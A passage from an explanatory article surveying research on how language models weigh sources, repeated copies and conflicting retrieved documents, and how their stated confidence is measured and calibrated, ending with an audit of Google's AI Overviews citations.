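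Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither table names a source, and 75% when the 1986 table is attributed to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user. Its preference for the registry on that pair is the difference, 20 percentage points, which excludes any preference for the date itself. Many models also favoured a table because it came first or second, so Schuster and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

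All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the circulation figures became article ID numbers, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

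The tables stay the same and only the labels change, so the labels cause the shift. The experiment can't show whether following the labels makes answers more accurate, because Sarah Kim has no real date of birth. On the web, label, style and truth tend to go together. A real registry's page, for example, is formally written and probably right about birth dates. If a model gave the registry's answer, we couldn't tell which of these features it had used, or whether it would still answer correctly if the page were out of date.

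A model can also rank sources sensibly but prefer one over another by the wrong amount. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points. If a government registry were right 90% of the time and a social media user 60%, Bayes' rule would give the registry's answer a probability of 86%, which is 36 points above an even split.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the stated preferences with the models' behaviour for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139 of these, the stated preference matched the behaviour in direction but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it went in the opposite direction. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that a model's ratings of how convincing a paragraph was bore little relation to how often that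 paragraph won. The credibility score that a model gives a website, as in Yang and Menczer's tests, may therefore not match the weight it gives the site's documents when answering.

Finally, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Without sources, seven of the models gave this option an average probability below 3%, and Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59%. Naming the sources hardly changed the probability for most models, although it should reduce abstention by giving a model some reason to choose between the tables. The probability fell to 46% for Qwen2.5 32B but rose from 46% to 56% for Qwen2.5 14B.

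### Repetition and real majorities

The ranking turned out to be easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues put one government table against social media users who gave the other answer, and presented the users' side in three ways:

| Evidence for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users as its sources | 6.2 points |
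| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media answer when it appeared in two tables, even if both came from the same user, but kept the government's answer when a single table named both users. In the first two rows, where two users support the claim, the effect is more than five times larger when the text appears twice than when it appears once. Repeating one user's table has nearly the same effect as adding a table from a second user. The models were therefore responding mainly to how often the text appeared.

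Bayes' rule would separate these cases differently. Suppose the registry is right 90% of the time, each user is right 60% of the time, and there are ten possible wrong dates. Against one user, the registry's date has a 79% probability of being correct. If a second, independent user gives the same date as the first, the users' date becomes more likely, at 69%. If the first user merely repeats the claim, the registry's date stays at 79%. On these figures, the models were right to switch when there were two separate tables. They were wrong to switch when one table was repeated, and wrong to keep the government's answer when one table named both users. If only two dates were possible, the registry's date would still be 80% likely after two independent users contradicted it, so any switch would be a mistake.

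*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also examines what happens when the same content is split into more records or merged into fewer. It cites a finding from a test called GroupQA that paraphrased documents making one argument could outweigh documents offering distinct support. Removing identical text from a prompt would therefore not prevent this effect, because the paraphrases would remain.

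Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Repetition even made the models favour a claim with no source over one with a source. The effect was strongest when neither claim had a source, so naming sources does reduce it somewhat.

They had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, called the student, to imitate the original model, called the teacher. The teacher saw each pair of tables once, and the student saw the pair both with and without one table repeated. Training minimised

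L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The student therefore learns to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once, while keeping the teacher's other preferences.

Schuster and colleagues trained the student on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources, with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government table competed with one without a source, repetition moved the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the student's by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government table. When the competing table came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

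These results come from one small model, and the researchers don't know whether they would carry over to realistic documents. The student also treated two tables from different users more like one table naming both, so the training may reduce the weight it gives to a real second source as well as to a repeated one. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well in this experiment, but deciding what counts as a duplicate is much harder on the web.

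### Whether confidence follows Bayes' rule

A model can choose the right side of a conflict and still be too sure of it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether evidence moves a model's confidence in the direction that Bayesian norms require. Evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it alone. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, using the confidence that the model stated in words:

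| Evidence in the prompt | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Correct, plus false versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Correct evidence raised GPT-4o's confidence. False evidence lowered it by five points, but irrelevant text lowered it by slightly more. When the prompt contained both correct sentences and sentences that contradicted them, confidence was almost as high as with the correct sentences alone. Accuracy was high too, so the model seems to have picked out the right information, perhaps with help from its memory.

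GPT-3.5 had a more serious failure on arithmetic. False working raised its average confidence from 74% to 93%, while only 2.3% of its answers were right. This is as bad for a user as a violation of the Bayesian rule, but it isn't quite one, because the rule concerns confidence in a fixed answer. Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and false working may well have led it to a new answer in which it had high confidence.

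They also compared evidence from a reputable source with evidence from an anonymous post or an individual, where both contained the correct answer. Across this and three similar comparisons, such as recent against older findings, stronger evidence significantly raised the models' stated confidence. However, accuracy was higher with the less credible source. The probabilities the models assigned to their own words didn't reliably reflect the strength of the evidence.

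### Whether newer models discount copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles.

They then gave four models reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The reports didn't contradict one another, so the experiment tested the cumulative effect of agreement. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were their only evidence.

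| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
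| Three copies from three outlets, with a table showing their shared origin | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report. The rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from one report to three copies wasn't statistically significant, but it accepted the claim every time it was given three differently worded reports. Accepting the claim on that basis would be reasonable only if the reports came from independent reporting.

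Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly, perhaps too strongly, to information about origin. Three copies of one story should count about as much as the story itself, but the model accepted the claim 64% of the time after a single report and never after three copies with the note. Having to answer "True" or "False" may partly explain this. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure", the model accepted 11% of claims after one report and 59% after three copies without the note, and it answered "Unsure" every time it saw the note.

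None of the four models accepted more of the copied claims when Reuters, AP and BBC News replaced the invented outlets. This is compatible with the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because no other source in this experiment contradicted the claims.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies before the model saw them. They inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were plain and 14% when they were rewritten. Filtering also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points with one model and 10 with another. Ordinary text matching had missed every rewritten article, so they looked for reports that added almost no new names to an earlier one. That worked well on rewrites by language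 models, but it recognised only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source.

For 2026 frontier models, the best evidence comes from Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They wrote 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each give three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The reports from one source can be independent of each other, exact copies, or something in between. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so every puzzle has an exact answer. If the two answers start out equally likely and we look at one source alone, three agreeing reports from it have these values:

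| Correlation between one source's reports | Worth in independent reports | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

The formula for the effective number of sources gives 1.9 and 1.4, which are close to the middle values. Counting each source once, a common way to correct for copying, is right only in the last row.

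Shao and colleagues tested prompts that tell a model to count each source once. When reports were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly produces an error of that size, so without the instruction both models must have been almost exactly right. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 when reports were uncorrelated and lowered it by 0.030 when they were exact copies, which suggests that the model had been counting copies as separate evidence.

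In these puzzles, the prompt states how closely the reports depend on one another, so the puzzles test whether a model can do the calculation. A search assistant would first have to notice that its pages share an origin. No published test seems to give a current frontier model ordinary web pages with an undisclosed common origin and measure whether the model adjusts its confidence for the copying.

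## Tests of whether confidence falls when documents conflict

Retrieval-augmented models are more often right when many of the passages they retrieve contain the right answer. Izacard and colleagues measured this with Atlas on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU by counting how often the text of the correct option appeared in the retrieved passages. Atlas was right on 55% of questions when the correct option didn't appear, and on 77% when it appeared more than 15 times.

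### Why this count isn't a confidence score

Few questions had frequent mentions of the correct option, which appeared at least once in the top 25 passages for only 30% of questions. Atlas scored 56.4% overall, so it must have been right on roughly 60% of those questions, and the gain that went with a typical mention was much smaller than the rise to 77%. Agreement between passages may not have caused the gain, because a well-documented subject has more pages to retrieve and also takes up more of the model's training text, so the model may already know more about it.

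The larger problem is that the count is of mentions of the right answer, which the system doesn't know. It can only count mentions of the option it is about to choose, which may be wrong. Suppose the right option appears more than 15 times on 60 questions, and the system gets 77% of them, or 46, right. On another 100 questions, a wrong option appears more than 15 times, perhaps because it is a common word or a popular misconception, and the system chooses it on 40 of them. The chosen option then appears more than 15 times on 86 questions, and the system is right on only 46 of them, or 53%. If it reported 77% confidence on all 86, it would be overconfident by 24 percentage points.

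A usable confidence score has to account for mentions of competing answers as well as mentions of the model's own answer. It should fall when some of the passages support a different answer.

### Changing the answer in some of the passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether confidence falls when documents conflict, using Fusion-in-Decoder, the design Atlas uses. Their model read 100 Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions or TriviaQA. They kept the questions it answered correctly with a name, date, number or place. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer for Natural Questions, and about 22 for TriviaQA.

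They then replaced the answer in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those passages with a random one of the same type. In a passage about when the Buffalo Bills won their division, for example, 1995 became 1936. They compared the model's confidence before and after, using the probability it gave to the words of the answer. This table shows how often confidence in the correct answer fell:

| Answer-bearing passages changed | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
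|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 52% | 74% |

On Natural Questions, confidence fell in about half the cases, regardless of how many passages supported the other answer. It would also fall about half the time if the changes were unrelated to the conflict. On TriviaQA, confidence fell more often, but in more than a quarter of cases it did not fall. These figures don't measure how far confidence fell, so a drop from 95% to 94% counts the same as a drop from 95% to 50%.

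The bottom row is puzzling because, with every mention changed, the model gave the original answer only about 2% of the time on Natural Questions, so the probability of that answer must almost always have dropped. The paper describes the figures as confidence in the correct answer, but they would make more sense as confidence in whichever answer the model gave. If so, the model was often as confident in the random substitute as it had been in the correct answer.

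Chen and colleagues found that a few passages determined most answers, which likely explains the weak response. They kept the original answer in only the three passages that received the most attention and replaced it with a substitute in the other 14 or so. The model still gave the original answer to 69% of the questions in Natural Questions and the substitute to 12%, even though more passages contained the substitute. Changing the top quarter of passages, ranked by either retrieval score or attention, altered about 30% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter.

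The model's memory also favored the original answer. When half the passages in Natural Questions were changed at random, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% of the time. On questions whose answers hadn't appeared in its training questions, the gap narrowed to 45.5% against 27.5%. Some substitutes were also so absurd that a model could reasonably stay confident despite the conflict. In one case, the song title "Heartbreak Hotel" was the substitute answer to a question about which team the Lions had played on Thanksgiving.

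Chen and colleagues also edited the sentences so that they no longer supported any answer, for example by saying that the 1995 Bills "did not win" their division. When they negated every answer sentence that the model saw, it still gave the original answer 71% of the time. It did so 84% of the time when the sentences used "might" and 87% when they used the future tense. The absurd substitutes can't explain these results. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often confidence fell after such edits (30% to 40% in the main text and 59% to 70% in an appendix), so the answers are better evidence here. The model seems to have picked out a date from a familiar context without accounting for what the sentence claimed about it.

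### Training a second model to spot conflicts

Confidence can be measured by the probability of an answer's words or by a calibrator, a separate and usually smaller model that learns from past answers to predict whether a new one is right. Chen and colleagues gave their calibrator the answer's probability and a summary of the main model's internal vectors. An ordinary calibrator responded to changed passages in 56% to 57% of cases on Natural Questions, slightly more often than the raw probability did.

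They then trained calibrators specifically to reject questions with conflicting passages, using three kinds of conflict. One kind used the random substitutes. In another, the question was ambiguous, and different passages answered different readings of it. The third mixed passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia, so that some were out of date. These are the scores on each kind:

| Conflicts used in training | Random substitutes | Ambiguous questions | Old and new passages |
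|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own confidence) | 28.2% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Random substitutes | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Old and new passages | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

A calibrator trained on conflicts made by random substitution detected other such conflicts almost perfectly but was nearly useless on ambiguous questions. It had probably learned to notice names and dates that didn't fit their surroundings, which real disagreements rarely contain. Training on realistic conflicts generalized better, even with far fewer examples. The results for old and new passages are less certain than the others because they come from only 55 questions.

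The lowest scores may cover only the conflicting half of each set. The other half had no conflict and a correct answer, so a system that accepted every answer should have scored 50%, and 13% looks too low to be ordinary accuracy. The gap between 98.6% and 13.6% is large enough that the main conclusion holds either way.

Neither the model nor the calibrators used source identity, which would have added little information because all the passages came from Wikipedia. A calibrator of this kind can learn at most that the passages disagree, which is enough for abstention. To assign one answer a 90% probability, it would need information about the sources supporting each answer.

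### Ten samples are not ten sources

Newer methods get confidence from several answers instead of one. The researcher puts the same question to the model repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measures how much the answers vary. A popular measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It groups the answers by meaning, much as RA-RAG does with the answers from its sources, so that "Arsenal" and "Arsenal F.C." count as one answer. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the entropy is

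H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose the system samples ten answers to the question about the bridge and uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. If all ten answers mean 1912, the entropy is 0. If eight mean 1912 and two mean 1915, the entropy is 0.50, and an even split between the two dates gives 0.69. Higher entropy means more uncertainty.

Ten matching samples all come from the same model reading the same pages, so they should not be counted as ten independent witnesses. If the pages all repeat one mistaken press release, every sample may repeat the mistake, and the entropy will then be zero. In terms of the earlier formula for correlated sources, sampling reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words but does not correct errors in the documents. More samples give a better estimate of what this model will answer, given these pages.

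Agreement among samples can also hide disagreement among sources. Suppose one page gives 1912, an equally reliable page gives 1915, and the model gives a 95% probability to the year it reads first. Ten samples would all give that year about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the system would then report no uncertainty even though its evidence is evenly split.

### Five rules for uncertainty after retrieval

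Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out how a good measure should change when a model receives documents. They compare the model's answer without documents to its answer with them, and state five axioms, or rules that any reasonable measure should satisfy. The right-hand column shows what happened to semantic entropy in Llama 2 7B on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works:

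| Axiom | Answer after retrieval | Documents | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | Unchanged | Support it | Fall | 3.78 to 3.21 |
| 2. Negatively consistent | Unchanged | Contradict it | Rise | 4.16 to 3.55 |
| 3. Positively changed | Changed | Contradict the old answer, support the new one | Fall | 4.89 to 3.02 |
| 4. Negatively changed | Changed | Support the old answer, contradict the new one | Rise | 4.15 to 3.55 |
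| 5. Neutrally consistent | Unchanged | Irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 to 4.32 |

If a model names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium, for example, and repeats the answer after reading that the club plays at Old Trafford, axiom 2 requires it to be less certain than before. Semantic entropy fell when it should have risen in such cases, and also when retrieval changed a right answer to a wrong one. It fell by about 0.6 whether the documents should have raised or lowered the model's confidence.

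The other methods did no better. Soudani and colleagues tested seven measures on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both older open models, with 3,000 questions from each of three collections. The measures generally satisfied axioms 1 and 3, but none fully satisfied axioms 2, 4 and 5. Since axioms 1 and 3 both require uncertainty to fall, a measure that dropped whenever the prompt contained documents would satisfy them.

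On PopQA, Mistral's average semantic entropy was 5.66 without documents, 3.26 with a document that contained the answer, and 3.73 with a deliberately irrelevant document. The irrelevant document thus reduced entropy about 80% as much as the useful one.

The main test assumed that the documents supported right answers and contradicted wrong ones. A retriever can return documents that do neither, so some cases under axiom 2 may have involved no contradiction. A second version used a classifier to compare the answers with the documents, and the results were similar.

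Soudani and colleagues assume that the documents are factually correct and don't contradict one another. These assumptions make the axioms easy to state, but they rule out the situations in which source reliability and agreement matter most. If all documents are true, any supported answer is true, so p(true | supported) is 1.

Without the assumptions, axiom 3 can require the wrong change. Suppose a model correctly answers from memory that Theo Walcott plays for Everton, then wrongly switches to Arsenal after reading documents from an outdated index. Axiom 3 requires its uncertainty to fall, because the documents contradict the old answer and support the new one. Axiom 1 would still make sense for fallible documents if the drop in uncertainty depended on their reliability, and if copies of a page the model had already read caused no further drop.

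The proposed remedy has the same limitation. Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty measured after retrieval by

1.20 − (0.05E + 0.05R₁ + 0.90R₂)

where E is how closely the two answers match in meaning, and R₁ and R₂ are how well the documents support the answers from before and after retrieval. All three run from 0 to 1. In the best version, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck supplies the two support scores. If the answer doesn't change and the documents fully support it, the multiplier is 0.20. If the answer doesn't change and they don't support it at all, the multiplier is 1.15.

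With Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA, which are useful gains in telling right answers from wrong ones. But the correction gives nearly all its weight to whether the documents support the final answer and ignores who wrote them. In the Walcott case, E and R₁ are 0 and R₂ is 1, so the multiplier is 0.30, which cuts the uncertainty about a false answer by 70%.

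### Teaching a model to state lower confidence

Users of commercial models usually can't see token probabilities, and repeated sampling costs money. A simpler option is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely these percentages matched accuracy in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When given three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, every model had an average calibration error above 0.4.

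To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave the models one passage with the right answer and added two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of questions, with the right passage in first place:

| Passages in the prompt | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| With two on the same topic that don't answer the question | 0.15 | 0.58 |
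| With two irrelevant ones | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| With two that contradict it | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Contradictory passages harmed the reliability of the model's confidence far more than irrelevant passages did. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Putting the correct passage last instead of first helped somewhat, but the calibration error was still 0.45.

Average confidence hardly changed when the contradicting passages were added, but accuracy dropped, so calibration got worse. The drop in accuracy was to be expected, because two false passages outnumbered the true one and nothing in the test identified a better source. A careful human reader might also have picked the wrong answer, but the models failed to express the doubt such a reader would have felt. Adding passages that were merely unhelpful even raised the models' average confidence, consistent with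 the drop in entropy that Soudani and colleagues measured.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, NOVA, trains models to follow three rules. When passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its own knowledge and give the confidence it would have had without any documents. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should also answer from its own knowledge.

The models generated their own training examples. For each question, a model wrote 16 responses, each judging whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, then giving an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or failed to apply the rules. From the rest, they kept the response with the lowest Brier score for each question. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and 1 for a right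 answer or 0 for a wrong one. Of the 96,000 responses per model, 1,945 remained for fine-tuning.

Averaged over the four models, the calibration error on test questions with generated noise changed as follows:

| Method | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and percentages only | 0.41 |
| Rules in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.35 |
| NOVA | 0.30 |

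The full method lowered the error by 10.9 percentage points with three passages and by 8.0 points with five. Fine-tuning on the final percentages alone did not lower the error on average, so the written judgements about the passages seem to matter. Putting the rules in the prompt gave about half the improvement without any training. On passages from a real search engine for Wikipedia, NOVA's average error was also about 0.30, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary prompt. Three of the models became slightly more accurate, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

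An average error of 0.30 is still very high. Liu and colleagues cite a standard by which anything above 0.25 is unsatisfactory. They left out larger and commercial models, so their results don't establish how badly current search assistants are calibrated.

In one case, three passages name three different home planets for a character from *The Simpsons*. The untrained Llama model picked a wrong one and gave its confidence as 80%. After training, it identified the conflict and gave 10%. If all three passages are equally credible, confidence in any one answer should be at most about 33%, so 10% is much closer than 80% to what the evidence justified.

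The conflict rule is less suitable when the passages aren't equally credible. Suppose a registry of reliability 0.95 answers yes to a question and an anonymous post of reliability 0.6 answers no. By Bayes' rule, the registry's answer is 93% likely to be right if the two sources are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Under NOVA's rule, the model would set both aside and consult its memory, which might be years out of date. Anyone who could get one contradictory page into the search results could make the system disregard good evidence. Liu and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a model can't reliably determine which external evidence is correct. That was true of their unattributed passages, but a system with ratings or records of each source's past accuracy could often judge better.

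### Changing the search as well as the answer

In systems that search repeatedly, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces R2C, a measure designed for such systems.

R2C first lets the system produce its usual answer and records the steps. It then reruns the process from some point along the way, after making one of three changes at random. It may have the model reword a search query, assume that what it has found so far is unhelpful and search again, or check its final answer against the question. The system continues from there to a new answer. Confidence is the share of reruns that reach the original answer:

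C = (number of matching answers) / (number of reruns)

If the first run gives 1912 for the bridge, and three reruns give 1912, 1915 and 1912, the confidence is 67%.

In tests with five systems, R2C's average AUROC was 0.82, more than 5% better than the best earlier methods. It also improved abstention by about 5%. With three reruns, it matched methods that used ten samples and used about 2.5 times fewer tokens. Soudani and colleagues attribute this partly to variety in the searches, since R2C consulted an average of 25 different documents for each score, compared with 16 for the other methods.

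That variety makes R2C a better test than repeated sampling from one fixed set of pages. If a reworded query brings up a page that gives a different year, the answer may change, which would lower confidence. But R2C measures agreement among the model's answers without recording which site supported each one, so three reruns that end at three copies of one press release give 100% confidence. Two reruns can also reach the same page by different routes. To compare sources more directly, R2C could stop each rerun from using sites that earlier runs had read, and group sites with a common origin before counting.

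The share of matching answers isn't a calibrated probability either. With three reruns it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a true answer found on one obscure but reliable page might score 33%. A system would have to learn from labelled examples how often answers with each score are right.

### Correcting confidence with labelled examples

That last step usually uses a calibration map, which replaces each raw confidence level with the system's accuracy at that level on questions with known answers. If answers with 90% raw confidence are right 60% of the time, the map turns 90% into 60%.

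The map works only if the relation between raw confidence and accuracy stays the same, and retrieval changes that relation. Suppose the developer fitted the map to a model without documents, and it corrects 90% to 60%. With three good documents in the prompt, the model still reports 90% but is now right 85% of the time. Its raw confidence is off by 5 percentage points, and the corrected figure is off by 25. An August 2026 study reported this kind of failure at a retrieval depth of three, where a map fitted before retrieval did worse than raw confidence. The opposite error is just as possible with misleading documents, which can lower accuracy without changing confidence. A developer would therefore need to fit the map with retrieval switched on and check it separately on questions where the documents conflict.

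Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off instead. The system scores every passage or claim and drops those below the cut-off. Suppose a developer has the scores of 99 claims known to be true, and sets the cut-off at the tenth lowest. If a new true claim comes from the same mixture of questions and sources, the chance that it falls below the cut-off is at most 10/100, or 10%. The guarantee holds even if the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly, but the filter will then let many false claims through.

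The guarantee depends on what the developer's labels meant. If the developer labelled a claim as good because a retrieved document supported it, the filter keeps at least 90% of supported claims, and some of those will be false. The 90% is also an average over the whole mixture of claims, so the filter might keep nearly all true claims about geography and lose a third of those about tax law. A developer could include source identity in the score, for example by adding a site's past accuracy to a measure of support. The conformal method does not require this, and its guarantee does not account for sources that copy one another.

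### Judging the evidence or finding the label

Search can also make a model appear to judge certainty better without changing how it weighs evidence. In a 2025 study, access to search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at assigning confidence categories from 48.7% to 89.3%. Taken at face value, this suggests that a model with good documents can tell well-established claims from doubtful ones. That would be a much better result than small open models achieved with contradictory passages.

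The result is less informative if search could find the published confidence labels. Expert panels often print a phrase such as "high confidence" next to the finding it describes, so a model that finds the page can copy the phrase without assessing any evidence. If search found the label for a share s of the statements and made no difference to the rest, accuracy with search would be s + (1 − s) × 0.487. Finding the label for 79% of the statements would therefore be enough to explain the whole improvement from 0.487 to 0.893.

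A search assistant is often right to copy the label, because the panel has usually considered more evidence than the assistant could. But copying doesn't help with a question that no panel has assessed, and the two accuracy figures alone can't show whether an assistant copied the label or judged the evidence itself.

Izacard and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested Atlas, because some MMLU questions were on the web with their answers. They searched the retrieved passages for text that closely matched the questions and estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked. When they removed the suspect passages and ran the model again, its score fell only from 56.4% to 55.8%. The same check would work for confidence categories. Researchers could remove every page that prints the label, leave the underlying research in the index, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

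## Audits of AI search products

Outsiders auditing a commercial AI search product can send it questions, save the answers and links, and read the linked pages. This lets them check whether the linked sites have a good reputation, whether the pages support the answer, and often whether the answer is right. They can't change the documents the product uses or see the probability of each word, as researchers can with open models.

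The broadest audit of this kind concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results for some searches. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes them using pages from Google's search systems. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using queries from Google's public list of trending searches in the United States. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. About half of the searches were about sport, so the sample differs from what people ordinarily look up.

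### The credibility of the cited sites

Every overview cited at least one page, and the median was eight. Xu and colleagues scored the sites with the merged list of expert ratings described earlier, which rates each site from 0 to 1. Reuters has 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages that the overviews cited averaged 0.732, and the ordinary results on the first page of the same searches averaged 0.611. However, the top one to three results scored higher than the cited pages.

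Xu and colleagues note that earlier work using MBFC's ratings found the opposite, and suggest the ratings may have been too coarse. But when they applied MBFC's ratings to their own data, the cited pages still scored higher, so the disagreement probably comes more from the searches or their dates than from the ratings.

They also tried an average of expert ratings by Lasser and colleagues, and a score by Burdisso and colleagues that depends on how news sites link to one another. Each comparison uses only sites that appear in both lists. A positive number means that the cited pages scored higher:

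| Second list | Gap on the main score | Gap on the second list's score |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC | +0.133 | +0.106 |
| Lasser and colleagues | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Burdisso and colleagues | +0.005 | −0.007 (not significant) |

The middle column uses the same score throughout, but the credibility gap between cited pages and ordinary results almost disappears in the last two rows, which cover a different set of sites. Posts by ordinary users on social media, video sites and forums made up 41% of first-page results but only 14% of citations. The overviews' advantage seems to come mostly from citing fewer such posts, and little from choosing better news outlets.

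The scores measure reputation, and 40% of the citations went to sites that had no score. Google describes its overviews as "backed up by top web results", but 29.8% of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search. Citations to these sites scored slightly higher on average than the others (0.758 against 0.724). Google therefore seems to choose pages for its overviews differently from how it ranks ordinary results, and this doesn't appear to lower the quality of the pages it cites.

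### Whether the cited pages support the answer

To measure support, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single factual claims. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
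| Ambiguous | Both support and contradiction | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%. In one claim labelled incorrect, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In one claim labelled omitted, an overview named AXS as a place to buy Coachella tickets, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

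Two people checked 100 of the labels by hand, 20 of each kind, and found that the model was right on 98. Both mistakes overstated the support for a claim. The step that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, and the support rate for those facts is unknown.

The 11% figure is probably too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, so if a claim came from a YouTube video, the model would usually label it omitted. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one social media or video page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some other pages had changed before the researchers read them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, mainly because the overviews gave live weather figures and the forecast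 pages had since been updated.

The test was lenient in counting a claim as supported if any cited page supported it, so a reader might have to open all eight pages to find the right one.

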